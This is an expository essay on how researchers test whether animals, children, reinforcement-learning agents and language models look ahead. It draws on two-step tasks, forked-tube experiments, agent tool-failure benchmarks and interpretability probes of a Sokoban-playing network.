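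The most informative trials are those in which an unusual transition ends in a reward. Suppose the player values the best option on each screen at 0.5, presses the left key, lands on the blue screen against the odds and wins. With a learning rate of 0.2, the value of the blue screen's best option rises to 0.6. A lookahead agent weighs the two screens by how often each key leads to them. The formula in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) gives

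left key: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

right key: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57.

The agent should therefore switch to the right key, even though the left key just led to a win. An agent that caches one score per key raises the left key's score and tends to press it again. Daw and colleagues found both tendencies in people's choices.

This pattern is weaker evidence than it first appears because, as Momennejad and colleagues note, a successor representation predicts it too. Akam and colleagues simulated agents whose ways of choosing were known and found further problems. The first is that lookahead brings almost no extra reward in the original task. With the best possible settings, a cached-value agent won on 55.8% of trials and a lookahead agent on 55.7%. Neither did significantly better than an agent that made its first key press at random and learned only which options to choose on the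 screens.

Akam and colleagues expected researchers to use simpler versions of the task with animals, which are less willing to work for little gain. They tested one in which the usual transition happened 80% of the time and each screen had a single option. One screen gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swapped in blocks of trials. Lookahead had an advantage in this version, winning on 64.9% of trials against 59.4% for cached values.

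But in this version even the cached-value agent appeared to take transitions into account. An agent that strongly prefers one key is more often right, and a correct key more often leads to a win after a usual transition or a loss after an unusual one. The cached-value agent ignores the transition, but it tends to repeat its choice after such trials because its preference was already strong. Akam and colleagues confirmed that adding a measure of whether the choice was correct removes this false signal.

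Two other reactive agents were harder to detect. One used the location of the last outcome as a cue. It pressed the left key after a win on red or a loss on blue, and the right key after a win on blue or a loss on red. These four responses produce the switch after an unusual win without calculating where a key leads. Researchers can identify this agent because only the last trial affects its choice, whereas earlier trials also influence a lookahead agent.

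The other agent tracked which screen was currently better and had a fixed response for each. Earlier trials influenced its choices much as they influenced the lookahead agent's, and with the best settings it won about as often. Akam and colleagues could distinguish the two only by fitting a model of each agent to the choices and comparing the fits. They suggest that such strategies are a particular concern with animals that have had long training, because they have had ample opportunity to learn the regularities.

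*The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a remedy in which the experimenters occasionally reversed the transitions, so that the usual screen for each key became the unusual one. A fixed rule such as "after a win on red, press left" then fails as often as it helps. Reversals make it much harder to imitate lookahead, though an agent with enough practice could in principle learn to recognise which mapping is in force and store a response for each combination. An agent can't learn this way if it is tested on a single choice after a new change.

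### Six rooms in a prompt

*Evaluating Cognitive Maps and planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) turned the human tests into written questions for language models. One story describes a lobby with two routes. Room 1 leads to room 3 and then room 5, where a chest holds 10 dollars. Room 2 leads to room 4 and then room 6, where a chest holds 50. The model first chooses between rooms 1 and 2. The reward version then describes the model being dropped into room 3, going on to room 5 and finding 100 dollars there. The path version instead states that room 3 now leads to room 6 and room 4 to room 5. Neither version states how the change affects the choice in the lobby.

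Across stories with different layouts and subjects, GPT-4 averaged 0.67 after reward changes and 0.60 after path changes, where 1 is a perfect score. It scored 0.21 when a reward change also altered the best choice along the way, compared with 0.99 when the goal was one step from the start. Much stronger models have replaced all the models in the study, so the scores are little evidence of how current systems would do, but the design is still instructive.

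In the six-room story, the correct answer is room 2 before the change and room 1 after either change. A model with the rule "if the story reports a change, give the other answer" would pass both versions. A model that guessed would be right half the time.

Momennejad and colleagues instead attribute the successes to the simpler stories spelling out each route from the lobby to the chest, so that the model only has to change one link in a path it has been given. Larger layouts listed only single connections, and models that had to assemble the routes themselves invented connections, went in loops or took needlessly long paths. In one task with densely connected clusters, GPT-4 at its least random setting failed all 30 attempts to find the shortest path to a place one cluster away. Models could list the connections correctly when asked, so the failures don't seem to come from not knowing the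 individual links.

The comparison between reward and path changes also means something different for a language model, because it reads each invented story once, while people in the 2017 experiments built up stored predictions by seeing the same sequences repeatedly. The model might form a summary such as "room 1 leads to 10 dollars" while reading the first half and rely on it later, but the gap between 0.67 and 0.60 is too small, and the stories too varied, to show that it did.

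The CogEval paper also reports an earlier finding that Dreamer v2, MuZero and PlaNet, reinforcement learning agents that learn a world model, failed to adapt flexibly when rewards changed. An agent can therefore fail a revaluation test even if it has a world model. In the maze, this could happen if the agent simulates only one move from the junction and uses a cached value for everything beyond it. It has seen that room B is empty, but its stored score for moving along the corridor is still 9. It values a right turn at 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 and goes right, because its lookahead stops before it reaches the change.

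### Learning of the change in words

Adams and Dickinson's rats learned from falling ill that a food was bad. A language model is usually told of a change in a sentence that is still in its input when it chooses.

Suppose a model has learned the two-room maze and then reads "room B is now empty". It may work out that the right turn leads through the corridor to an empty room, and go left for that reason. This counts as lookahead even if the prompt supplied every fact, just as it does when *Portia* traces a walkway by eye. The model may instead have learned from many stories and puzzles that people avoid a place after someone calls it empty. It could then go left without using the layout of the maze, so the correct answer alone doesn't show whether it looked ahead.

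The wording can also give away the choice. "The right-hand route no longer leads to a reward" links the lost reward directly to the first step, so the sentence should describe only the distant place.

A designer can test whether the agent is just giving a familiar answer by keeping the sentence the same and changing the numbers. If room B's prize has fallen to half a point, a right turn is worth 0.81 × 0.5 ≈ 0.41, and the agent should go left. If it has fallen to 5 points, a right turn is worth 4.05, and the agent should still go right. An agent that avoids any place it hears bad news about will wrongly go left in the second case.

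Two changes can also cancel out. In the six-room story, suppose the doors of rooms 3 and 4 swap destinations and the two chests swap contents. Room 2 now leads through room 4 to room 5, which holds 50 dollars, so the original answer is still correct. A model that always switches its answer after a change would fail, as would one that noticed only one of the changes. A model that never switches would also pass, so the designer has to mix these cases with stories in which the answer does change.

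An agent that can act may also discover the change itself before the run begins. For example, the designer could ask it to carry out only the last stage of a task, where it learns from an error message that a program it needs no longer accepts one file format. Later, the agent starts the whole task and chooses a format in the first stage. The error message did not refer to that choice, so the agent has to work out that the format it rules out in the last stage should also be avoided in the first.

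If the agent can write notes, the designer should check them for conclusions such as "use the other format next time." An agent that wrote this worked out the consequence when it found the error, not when it chose. Replay might help people pass a path test in a similar way. To test for lookahead at the moment of choice, the designer can let the agent keep the record of the error but not add conclusions to it.

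A further comparison could test whether long training affects agents as it does animals. One group of runs could give the agent a record of two successful right turns in the maze, and another group a record of fifty. In both groups, the agent would then learn that the far door is locked. The extra successes add no information about where the corridor leads, so if the agent switches after two but not after fifty, repetition has probably strengthened a tendency to turn right. As in the test with the recordings, the designer can ask the agent what a right turn now leads to, but only after it has chosen, because asking earlier might prompt the inference the test is meant to detect.

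## Does the next step change when a later constraint is announced?

In an announced-constraint test, the agent learns during the run about a limit on a step it has not yet reached, whereas a revaluation test changes the task before the run begins. The agent's next step is still as easy and useful as before, so an agent that reacts only to its present situation has no reason to choose a different one.

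Suppose an agent has to edit forty photographs, one per step, and then upload them. It can save each one as a large file or a small one, and it has been saving large files because they look slightly better. After the tenth photograph, it learns that the upload service no longer accepts files of that size. The agent can still save the eleventh photograph as a large file. But it can't transfer its edits from a large file to a small one, so it will have to redo the edits for every large file before the upload.

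| What the agent does with the message | Photograph 11 | At the upload | Photographs edited twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works out at once what it means for the upload | Small file | Edits the first 10 again, then uploads | 10 |
| Acts on it when the upload is the next step | Large file | Edits all 40 again, then uploads | 40 |
| Ignores it until the upload fails | Large file | Gets an error, edits all 40 again, then uploads | 40 |

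All three agents finish the task, so counting finished tasks doesn't distinguish them. The agent that ran into the error may even recover faultlessly, but this isn't evidence of lookahead, because a reactive agent can also respond to an upload that has already been refused. Avoiding the error isn't sufficient evidence either, because the message announcing the constraint is still in the agent's input when it reaches the upload and works as a present cue, like the note in the maze. Only the choice at photograph 11 separates the agent that looked ahead from the other two.

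An agent that carries on may also have looked ahead and found no reason to switch. If one command could shrink all forty files at the end, making large files for now would add almost no work. The designer therefore has to ensure that switching late creates extra work, as the repeated editing does here. The agent may also expect the service to lift the limit before the upload, so the message should state that the limit is permanent.

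### How far ahead a notice still matters

In the photograph example, the message mentions file size, which is what the agent is choosing. As in a revaluation test, the wording should not give away the choice, so a better notice would name only a distant place and leave the agent to find out whether its route goes there.

In this hypothetical example, an agent stands at a fork with a map of two routes that never rejoin. With no warning of closures, it takes route A in 80% of runs. In other runs, it first learns that a bridge has closed, and the map shows that the bridge is on route A. If the bridge is 10 steps ahead and the agent now takes route A in only 30% of runs, the warning has lowered that rate by 50 percentage points. If the bridge is 40 steps ahead and the rate falls only to 75%, the drop is 5 points.

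Some of that shift may come from the interruption, since any message might make an agent reconsider. The designer therefore also sends a notice of equal length about a bridge on neither route. Suppose route A then falls to 77%, a shift of 3 points.

| Distance to the closed bridge | Route A without a notice | Route A after the notice | Shift | Shift minus the effect of an irrelevant notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
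| 10 steps | 80% | 30% | 50 points | 47 points |
| 40 steps | 80% | 75% | 5 points | 2 points |

The subtraction simplifies to

shift(d) = P(A | irrelevant notice) − P(A | closure at distance d),

because the 80% cancels. For 10 steps, this is 77 − 30 = 47. An agent that ignores distant events has a shift of about zero at both distances. So does an agent that becomes wary of route A whenever it reads about a closed bridge, since it reacts equally to both notices.

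Small shifts take many runs to detect. With 100 runs for each notice, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points, which is small enough to detect a 47-point shift clearly but too large to distinguish a 2-point shift from noise. Reducing the standard error to one point would take about 3,650 runs for each notice.

A shift that shrinks with distance might come from lookahead that stops after a certain number of steps, or from discounting. If each route's reward lies just beyond its bridge, a longer distance lowers the present value of both rewards. An agent that chooses partly at random will then care less which route it takes, even if it traced both to the end. The designer can avoid this by fixing the length of both routes and moving only the bridge. Walking 40 steps to a closed bridge and back wastes more time than walking 10, so an agent that foresaw the closure at both distances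 should avoid that route at least as strongly when the bridge is farther away. If its shift still falls from 47 points to 2, discounting is no longer a good explanation.

### Numerals that change places

Experimenters can't announce a constraint to an animal, so they have changed things it can see. Biro and Matsuzawa (1999), in *Numerical ordering in a chimpanzee (Pan troglodytes)*, tested a chimpanzee that had to select three numerals between 0 and 9 on a screen in ascending order. Occasionally, the second and third numerals changed places immediately after she selected the first. She often made errors on these trials, and when she selected the middle numeral correctly, she took longer than usual.

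The chimpanzee's errors in this test are the evidence of planning, because they suggest that she had already prepared to touch the numeral's old position. An animal that simply looked for the lowest numeral left on the screen would have found it in its new position. Biro and Matsuzawa conclude that before her first choice she had established both the correct order and the movements needed to carry it out.

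But with only three numerals, an animal that had prepared just the second touch would make the same error. *Sequential responding and planning in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and rhesus macaques* (2004) describes a test that separates the two possibilities. Chimpanzees and macaques selected numerals or coloured squares in a learned order, and at some point two items changed places. The animals made more errors when the swapped items were the next two in the order than when they came later. Surprise at the movement can't fully explain the errors, since items moved in both cases.

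On other trials, masks covered all the remaining items after the first selection. The animals then did better than chance for only one more selection. The researchers concluded that the animals planned only the next selection and not the whole sequence. An animal that planned the whole sequence could produce the same result if it forgot the later positions once they were covered. The swap trials did not depend on remembering covered positions, and they support the same conclusion.

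Even a complete plan would not have changed the first choice, because the lowest numeral is the correct one to touch first whatever comes after it. These experiments therefore measure how far ahead an animal prepares its movements, which is a kind of anticipation, but they do not show that a later step determined an earlier one.

An experiment with four rhesus monkeys comes closer to an announced constraint, because a change of context signaled what had changed in the task. *Non-human primates can flexibly learn serial sequences and reorder context-dependent object sequences* reports that the monkeys learned sequences of five objects, A to E. When the context changed, B and D switched positions, so the new order was A, D, C, B, E. Three of the four monkeys were more likely to make this swap than to choose C by mistake. Sometimes they swapped only after wrongly choosing B, which is recovery,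 and sometimes before making any error.

Swapping before an error shows that a monkey used the cue without waiting for feedback. But both orders began with A, so no monkey had to change an earlier step because a later one had changed. A monkey that had seen the new order before could also have learned to choose D after A in that context. This corresponds to the agent in the photograph example that acts on the message only when it reaches the upload.

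### When two outcomes are possible

An agent can also be told that a change is coming but not what it will be. Redshaw and Suddendorf gave apes and children a simple version of this problem in 2016. An experimenter drops a reward into a vertical tube that forks into two exits, and the reward falls out of one of them. A participant who covers one exit catches it half the time on average, while one who holds a hand under each exit always catches it. The hands have to be in place before the reward comes out because there is no time to move them afterward.

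Seed and Dickerson report in *Future thinking* that children's performance rose steadily with age. Two-year-olds did not consistently cover both exits, but most of the older children did. The apes performed about as well as the two-year-olds. Hope, Dittakul and colleagues (2025) report in *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?* that by age four, children covered both exits immediately and kept doing so.

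As in detour tests, the first trials are the most informative, because an agent could later learn from reward to cover both exits. In *Can chimpanzees conceive of mutually exclusive future possibilities?*, Redshaw and Suddendorf count 14 primates across several of their studies. Three chimpanzees, one orangutan and one capuchin monkey covered both exits without having seen anyone do it, but all five later went back to covering one. An animal that understood why covering both exits worked would have had little reason to stop.

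Hope and colleagues gave a similar tube to 12 Asian elephants, which could cover both exits by scooping with the trunk. One elephant did so in 89 of her 299 solo trials (about 30%), and the other eleven rarely or never did. The elephants had no demonstration trials, so they had to learn from experience how the tube worked.

One possible explanation for failure on this task is that the movement is awkward. Engelmann and his co-workers have argued that it does not come naturally to chimpanzees, but Redshaw and Suddendorf reply that five of their animals produced it spontaneously. *Young children's capacity to imagine and prepare for certain and uncertain future outcomes* describes a control for this, a double tube in which two balls drop at once, one from each exit. A child needs the same two-handed movement to catch both balls, but both outcomes are certain. A child who covers both exits of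 the double tube but only one exit of the forked tube can make the movement. *Comparing chimpanzees' preparatory responses to known and unknown future outcomes* (2018) applies a similar comparison to chimpanzees.

Some participants may also misunderstand tubes. Seed and Dickerson note that young children and chimpanzees have expected food dropped into a slanted or S-shaped tube to fall straight down. In an experiment they describe, a toy mouse could go down either branch of a forked slide. Only a minority of three- to five-year-olds put out two mats to catch it, yet the children could answer questions about where the mouse would have been if it had gone the other way. So they could represent the alternative and still fail to prepare for it. Engelmann, Völter and colleagues (2024), in *Modal reasoning in non-human animals*, agree with Redshaw and Suddendorf that there is no simple, decisive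 test of whether participants who can't speak represent alternative possibilities.

The reward falls almost as soon as the hands are in place, so the task tests anticipation only a moment ahead. A test for an AI agent could put more steps between the choice and the outcome. Suppose the agent is choosing a file format for a task that ends, many steps later, with one of two programs. Format X works only with the first program, format Y works only with the second, and format Z works with both but lowers the final score from 10 to 9. While the agent can use either program, X or Y is the better choice because it scores 10. Then the agent receives a message that one of the programs, chosen at random, will be unavailable. Choosing X or Y now scores 5 on average, and Z still scores 9. An agent that guesses which program will remain will be right half the time, like an ape that covers one exit.

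### Tools that fail without warning

Several recent tests put obstacles in front of language-model agents. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has 327 retail tasks, such as checking an order's status, and 1,665 tools for looking up information. An agent can't see the full set of tools, so it has to describe what it needs and receives a short list of matches. It then uses the result of one tool as the input for another. The shortest solutions take five to nine tool calls.

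In the blocked version, the environment replaces some of the necessary tools with faulty or misleading ones. Some return an error, some return a wrong value (such as "tuna" for the status of a refund), and others do a related but different job. At least one path to the answer always remains. GPT-5.4 solved 51.90% of the tasks without blocks, around 30% when the blocks left a single path, and 11.36% when that path was the longest.

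The agent learns of a block only when it retrieves or calls the replacement, so it can't account for the block earlier. The drops in accuracy therefore measure recovery. Liu and colleagues found that recovery was hardest when a tool failed silently. Agents never passed an error message to a later tool, but when a tool returned a false value without an error, GPT-5.4 reused the value in 55.9% of cases and Llama 3.3 70B in 75.5%. Telling agents to keep exploring after a wrong answer raised most models' accuracy by less than 5 points.

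*PlanBench-XL* uses the word "anticipation" to describe how agents search for tools. In forward anticipation, the agent searches for what it can do with the information it has. In backward anticipation, it searches for tools that could produce the information it wants. Across ten models, the share of searches that were backward had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy. Working back from the goal is one way to look ahead, but stronger models may do more of everything that helps, and a model could also have learned to search backward as a general habit.

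Agents may have selected tools reactively in the failed runs without blocks. In 78.0% of the cases where an agent made a call that brought it no closer to the answer, it had already retrieved a tool that could have helped. Recently retrieved tools accounted for 74.1% of the unhelpful calls, which could happen if agents preferred whatever appeared last. But that share is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the available tools were recent, and an agent might also pick a recent tool because it had just searched for it.

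Liu and colleagues list other tests from 2025 and 2026 with unreliable conditions, including ToolGym, where tools fail; OpaqueToolsBench, where tools are imperfect; and AgentNoiseBench, where the noise comes from users. As they describe them, these tests examine how an agent copes with problems it meets along the way, so they also measure recovery.

*PlanBench-XL* could be adapted to measure anticipation, because its software calculates every valid sequence of tool calls for each task. A designer could pick tasks in which losing a tool used late in the sequence changes which call should come next, and announce that loss several calls in advance. The agent's next call would show whether the notice had affected its choice.

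### A change that only feedback can reveal

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) describes a test in which an agent cannot predict the change, however far ahead it plans. The test is based on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. An agent handles scheduling requests over 90 turns, using three groups of five tools that all do the same job. Only one group is reliable at a time. The reliable group can change after turns 15, 40 and 65, while the names and descriptions of the tools stay the same. A failed call returns no explanation, so the agent can discover the change only from which calls succeed and which fail.

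The test measures the share of calls that go to the reliable group after each change and multiplies these shares to get the score. An agent that sends half its calls to the reliable group after each of three changes scores 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125.

A simple reactive rule does much better without any lookahead. Suppose an agent makes one call per turn, stays with a group as long as it works, and switches to an untried group when it fails. After a change, it fails once with the old group and then picks the correct one of the other two half the time, so it wastes 1.5 calls on average. Each period after a change lasts 25 turns, so its average share is 23.5/25, or 94%, and its score after three changes is about 0.83.

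The two language models in the study often did worse than this. MiMo-V2.5 tended to settle on a mixture of tools from groups it had used before. DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually committed early to sending either nearly all or nearly none of its calls to the reliable group. In one sequence of changes, 9 of its 16 runs ended with at most 20% of calls going there. The researchers then added an instruction to reuse whatever had worked and to switch groups after a failure, which is almost exactly the simple rule. With that instruction, DeepSeek-V4-Pro sent an average of at least 86% of its calls to the reliable group in the last period of every sequence. In a smaller trial with MiMo-V2.5, the instruction had no reliable effect.

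The researchers also varied how the tool descriptions presented the groups, using two other kinds of task. When the groups appeared to complement each other, agents tended to call one tool from every group on each turn. Like covering both exits of the forked tube, this ensures that some call succeeds whichever group is reliable. But the agents did this in response to the descriptions, and would have done so even without expecting a change. With four groups and three changes, this routine scores only (1/4)³, or about 0.016, even though the agent may complete every request.

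The researchers saved each session before a change and resumed it in several versions, including one in which nothing changed. A designer could test anticipation the same way, by resuming one saved session many times with the relevant notice, the irrelevant one or none. Because the runs would share the same history, a difference in the next action could only come from the notice or from chance.

However, announcing the next change of tools would not be enough to test lookahead. If an agent learns at turn 30 that its usual group of tools will stop working after turn 40, it can keep using that group for ten more turns without any disadvantage and then switch, which only requires remembering the notice. The choice at turn 30 has to limit what the agent can do later. For example, the rules could state that only the group that booked a meeting can later move it, and that the agent will have to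 move this meeting at turn 60. An agent that looks ahead should then book through a different group at turn 30, even though its usual one still works.

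## Can an agent trained without a planner come to look ahead?

Some agents have built-in lookahead. MuZero, a program that learns to play games, trains a world model and uses it to search before each move. Other agents are model-free, meaning their designers supply neither a world model nor a search procedure. Training adjusts them to earn more reward but does not require them to predict later states. The cached-value agent in the two-room maze was model-free, and it could not look ahead.

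A neural network trained without a planner might learn to look ahead. Training adjusts the network according to reward but doesn't prescribe what it computes between observation and action. If predicting later states earns more reward than reacting does, training may produce a network that predicts them. A built-in world model isn't enough to establish that an agent looks ahead either, since MuZero has one and still failed to adapt flexibly when rewards changed. Researchers therefore have to examine the trained agent to find out whether it looks ahead.

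### Thinking time in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a model-free network on puzzles with four boxes. The network has a memory laid out like the grid, and its main version makes three passes, called ticks, over each observation before it moves. No part of the network's design simulates moves or stores a search tree.

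After a billion training steps, the network solved 99% of Sokoban levels it had never seen. An agent built to simulate future moves solved 84%. But a network with no memory of earlier steps solved 96%, so a high Sokoban score is not enough to tell how an agent chooses its moves.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour instead of by mechanism. They pointed out that a network trained to imitate a planner almost perfectly is a hard case for any definition based on mechanism. In their view, an agent that plans should cope with new layouts, learn from relatively few examples, and do better when it has more time to compute.

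To test learning from few examples, the researchers trained networks on 900,000, 10,000 or 1,000 levels. With 10,000 levels, the main network did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on the ones it had trained on. For a smaller version, the gap was 33.5 points. The main network also lost only 3.5% of its performance on levels with seven boxes, after training on levels with four.

A network could not do this by storing a response to each layout, but it could still generalise reactively, because many useful cues recur across levels. For instance, a box in a corner can never move again, and an agent can learn to avoid pushing boxes into corners without working out what happens after a particular push.

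The thinking-time test is harder to pass with stored responses, because an agent that only looks up a response gains nothing from processing the same picture twice. Guez and colleagues held the trained agent still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, so that it processed the same picture repeatedly. The main network did about 5% better on medium-difficulty levels, whereas a simpler network with an ordinary memory did not improve.

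Even so, extra time could help for a reason other than lookahead. Each layer of the network mostly combines information from neighbouring squares, so it may take several ticks to connect distant parts of the grid. A network might use that time to recognise a familiar pattern and then react to it. The gain shows that the network keeps computing something useful, but not that it is computing later states.

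### Pacing before a push

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained the same kind of network and examined where the extra time helped. Six thinking steps raised its success rate by 4.7%, and the benefit shrank slightly beyond 16 steps. The agent could solve some levels only with thinking time. Without it, the agent pushed the first box in these levels onto a target about four steps too early.

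Such a push is tempting because putting a box on a target earns 1 point immediately, but finishing the level earns 10. The mistake resembles the left turn in the two-room maze.

The agent also sometimes walked in a loop and returned to the same square without touching a box, which gave it more time to compute. The penalty was 0.1 points per step, so a six-step loop lost 0.6 points. Since finishing the level earns 10 points, a loop of that length is worthwhile if it raises the chance of finishing by more than about 6 percentage points. The true threshold is lower, because an agent that has made a level unsolvable keeps losing points until time runs out.

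Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the loops gave the agent time to think. Most loops began in the first five steps of a level, when a bad push does the most damage. Forcing the agent to take six thinking steps eliminated about 75% of these early loops. The researchers also stopped the agent just as it was about to start a loop and gave it as many thinking steps as the loop would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed its original path for 30 steps or more. When they trained new agents with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving, those agents stood still instead of making many of their loops.

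Pacing is a preparatory action, since it has no immediate benefit but helps with a later push. The agent may pace without foreseeing this benefit. Training may have strengthened a tendency to walk around whenever the network's activity is unsettled, because doing so tended to precede success. The decision to pace could therefore be reactive even if the network looks ahead while the agent paces.

### Reading the plan and changing it

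To find out what the network computes during this time, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes on its activations, as Arghal and colleagues did with a language model. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, they looked for two predictions about each square of the grid, which were the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, if it ever did, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Their probes read only the activations at the matching place in the network's memory, and they did far better than probes that read the puzzle itself. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows mostly joined up into routes from boxes to targets.

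These routes extended many steps ahead. In the study by Taufeeque and colleagues, a similar probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps before they happened.

A probe can read information that the agent never uses, so both teams edited the activations to see whether the agent's moves changed. Bush and colleagues built 400 levels, each with a short route and a long route to the same result. The routes were for the agent itself in half of the levels and for a box in the other half. The agent normally took the short one. The researchers changed the activations on the short route to the pattern for "never" and added the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long route. For comparison, they added random patterns of about the same strength.

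| Layer edited | Agent takes its long route | With random patterns | Box takes its long route | With random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edits control the agent's behaviour, but they included squares at the fork, so part of the effect may have come from changing the next move directly rather than through the rest of the plan. In examples from the study, however, the decoded plan changed along with the behaviour and followed the long route. Editing only distant squares would give the most direct evidence of lookahead, because a reactive agent's first move could not depend on them.

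Taufeeque and colleagues used harder levels and about 24,000 test cases. When they changed the predicted direction of a box's next move, the agent pushed the box in the new direction in 49.3% of cases. Many of the failures involved pushes that would have trapped the box, for example against a wall when the target was elsewhere. Counting a case as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked raised the figure to 82.5%. In most cases, the agent also formed a better plan after the researchers stopped inserting a bad one. A network that only executed whatever direction its activations contained would not avoid bad pushes or recover from bad plans.

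### Is it a search?

The two teams disagree about how the agent forms its plan. Bush and colleagues describe the process as a search that runs forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. In their examples, the network marks out a route, then replaces it with a longer one when the first turns out to be blocked. They also held the agent still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and found that the decoded plan came closer to the agent's later behaviour over those ticks.

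Taufeeque and colleagues use "search" only for a process that generates several plans, estimates the value of each and picks the best. They found no sign that the network stores a value for each plan. The thinking time a level needed was also unrelated to how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, examined. They conclude, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search in this sense and may instead improve a single plan by rules of thumb.

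To look ahead as defined here, the agent has to work out where a push leads and use that to decide whether to make it. It doesn't have to compare complete plans. Following a route from a box and dropping it when it turns out to be blocked would be enough. The evidence that the plan controls the agent's moves is stronger than the evidence about how the plan arises, which rests largely on selected examples. How it arises matters because a network that recalled a ready-made plan from a similar training level would also act on it. However, Bush and colleagues observed plans forming in levels with extra boxes and in levels where walls appeared or disappeared during play, and a network could hardly have recalled those plans from training.

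Bush and colleagues also connected these plans to the thinking-time test. They saved a copy of the network after every million steps of early training and measured how well the probes could read its plan and how many more levels it solved when given five thinking steps. The two measures rose together. This makes it less likely that the extra time only helps the network recognise patterns, although many abilities improve together during training.

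Taufeeque and colleagues adapted the network to larger grids and tested it on long zigzag corridors. It solved every corridor on grids up to 15 × 15 but failed on larger grids, no matter how much thinking time it had. The corridors contained no difficult choices, so the failure suggests a limit on how far ahead the network can plan.

Sokoban is also an unusually favourable setting for learning to plan. The agent sees the whole grid, each move has only one possible result, and the network's memory has the same shape as the puzzle. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a network without this kind of memory and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, and they cite a 2024 study by Jenner and colleagues that found evidence of lookahead in a chess-playing network. But Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

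### Where a forager will be in a hundred steps

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, studied a model-free agent in a less orderly setting. Their simulated world, ForageWorld, is a 96 × 96 grid, and the agent sees only a 9 × 11 window of it. The agent has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators. Food is in scattered patches that run out and slowly refill, and the layout changes with each run.

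The agent earns 0.5 points per step while its health, food, water and energy are all above half, and 0.2 points less for each one that falls below. It therefore has an incentive to visit patches before it is starving. The network has a memory but no world model. In some experiments, the researchers also trained it to output its position relative to its starting point. Without this training, agents did worse in large arenas.

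The agent first explored in widening loops around its starting point, then began to travel directly between patches it had found. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) describe the results in an article for Harvard's Kempner Institute, also titled *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*. The agent preferred patches that it had visited recently and that had held more food. These preferences show that it remembered the patches, but they don't require lookahead, since it could have cached a value for each patch and headed for the patch with the highest value.

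The main evidence of planning comes from the network's activations. Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained a simple decoder to predict the agent's future position from the activations at one moment. The decoder was highly accurate at least 50 to 100 steps ahead, which they call "a strong indicator of planning". They argue that planning is hard to show from behaviour alone, because an agent walking towards food may be following a planned route, deciding moment by moment from memory, or using a simple rule.

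The same doubt applies to the decoder. Suppose an agent walks a fixed round of four patches that takes 400 steps. Its present position is enough to predict where it will be in 100 steps, even if the agent has only learned which way to leave each patch. In the foraging study, the decoder was trained on the first three quarters of a run and tested on the last quarter, in the same arena, so it could have learned the agent's usual rounds. The agent also spent about 26% of its steps asleep, when its position is easy to predict because it doesn't move.

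The researchers compared the decoder with a baseline that used the agent's average displacement. A more demanding baseline would be a second decoder that receives the agent's position, heading and recent path, but not its activations. If the first decoder still predicted later positions better, the activations would contain information about the future that an observer could not infer from the agent's movements. Editing the activations, as in the Sokoban experiments, could then test whether this information determines where the agent goes.

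### Planning later words

Language models raise a similar question, because their basic training rewards them for predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Anticipating later words can still improve these predictions, because the next word often depends on how the sentence will continue. Blondel and co-workers argued mathematically in 2025 that training on the next token is equivalent to training on whole sequences.

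One of the clearest examples of internal planning comes from a model writing a rhyming poem, which Lindsey and co-workers at Anthropic examined in 2025. Before the model began a new line, its activations already contained words that could end that line. When the researchers suppressed the word the model was going to use, it wrote a line ending in one of the others. The planned final word therefore helped determine the words before it. This meets the definition of lookahead, though only over the length of a line.

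Most other evidence comes from decoding later words from a model's activations without altering them, and it is harder to interpret. In a 2024 study, Wu and co-workers distinguished two reasons why activations might predict later words. The model may compute something that is useful only later, which makes its current prediction somewhat worse, or the computation that helps with the current word may also happen to help with later ones. Only the first resembles preparation. The second could explain why the activations of a model writing about a shipwreck predict that "lifeboat" will appear soon, since the topic is relevant to the current word as well.

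Pal and co-workers (2023) and Men and co-workers (2024) found that a model's activations mainly predict what it will output soon. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) tried to explain this in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*. They asked two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to produce 60 guesses at the heights of random British adults, then tested how well activations at one point in the list predicted later guesses. Predictions were good for the next few tokens but much worse further ahead.

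How well the activations predicted later guesses also depended on how far the model had got through the list. Yan and colleagues looked at predictions eight tokens ahead, at the third upcoming guess. The activations predicted that guess less well early in the list than later, when they accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in Llama's guesses and almost all of it in Qwen's. They suggest that a prompt written by a human is slightly unfamiliar to a model, which leaves it uncertain what to write, and that its plan settles as its own text accumulates and the context becomes more familiar.

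A model that falls into a repeating pattern would produce the same result. The models always output their most probable next token, which can make a list repetitive, and later numbers in a repetitive list are easy to predict from earlier ones. To separate the two explanations, researchers could try to predict the third guess from the numbers already written. Each regression for the eight-token test was also fitted to only 69 lists, with thousands of activation values as possible predictors, so its accuracy should be measured on other lists.

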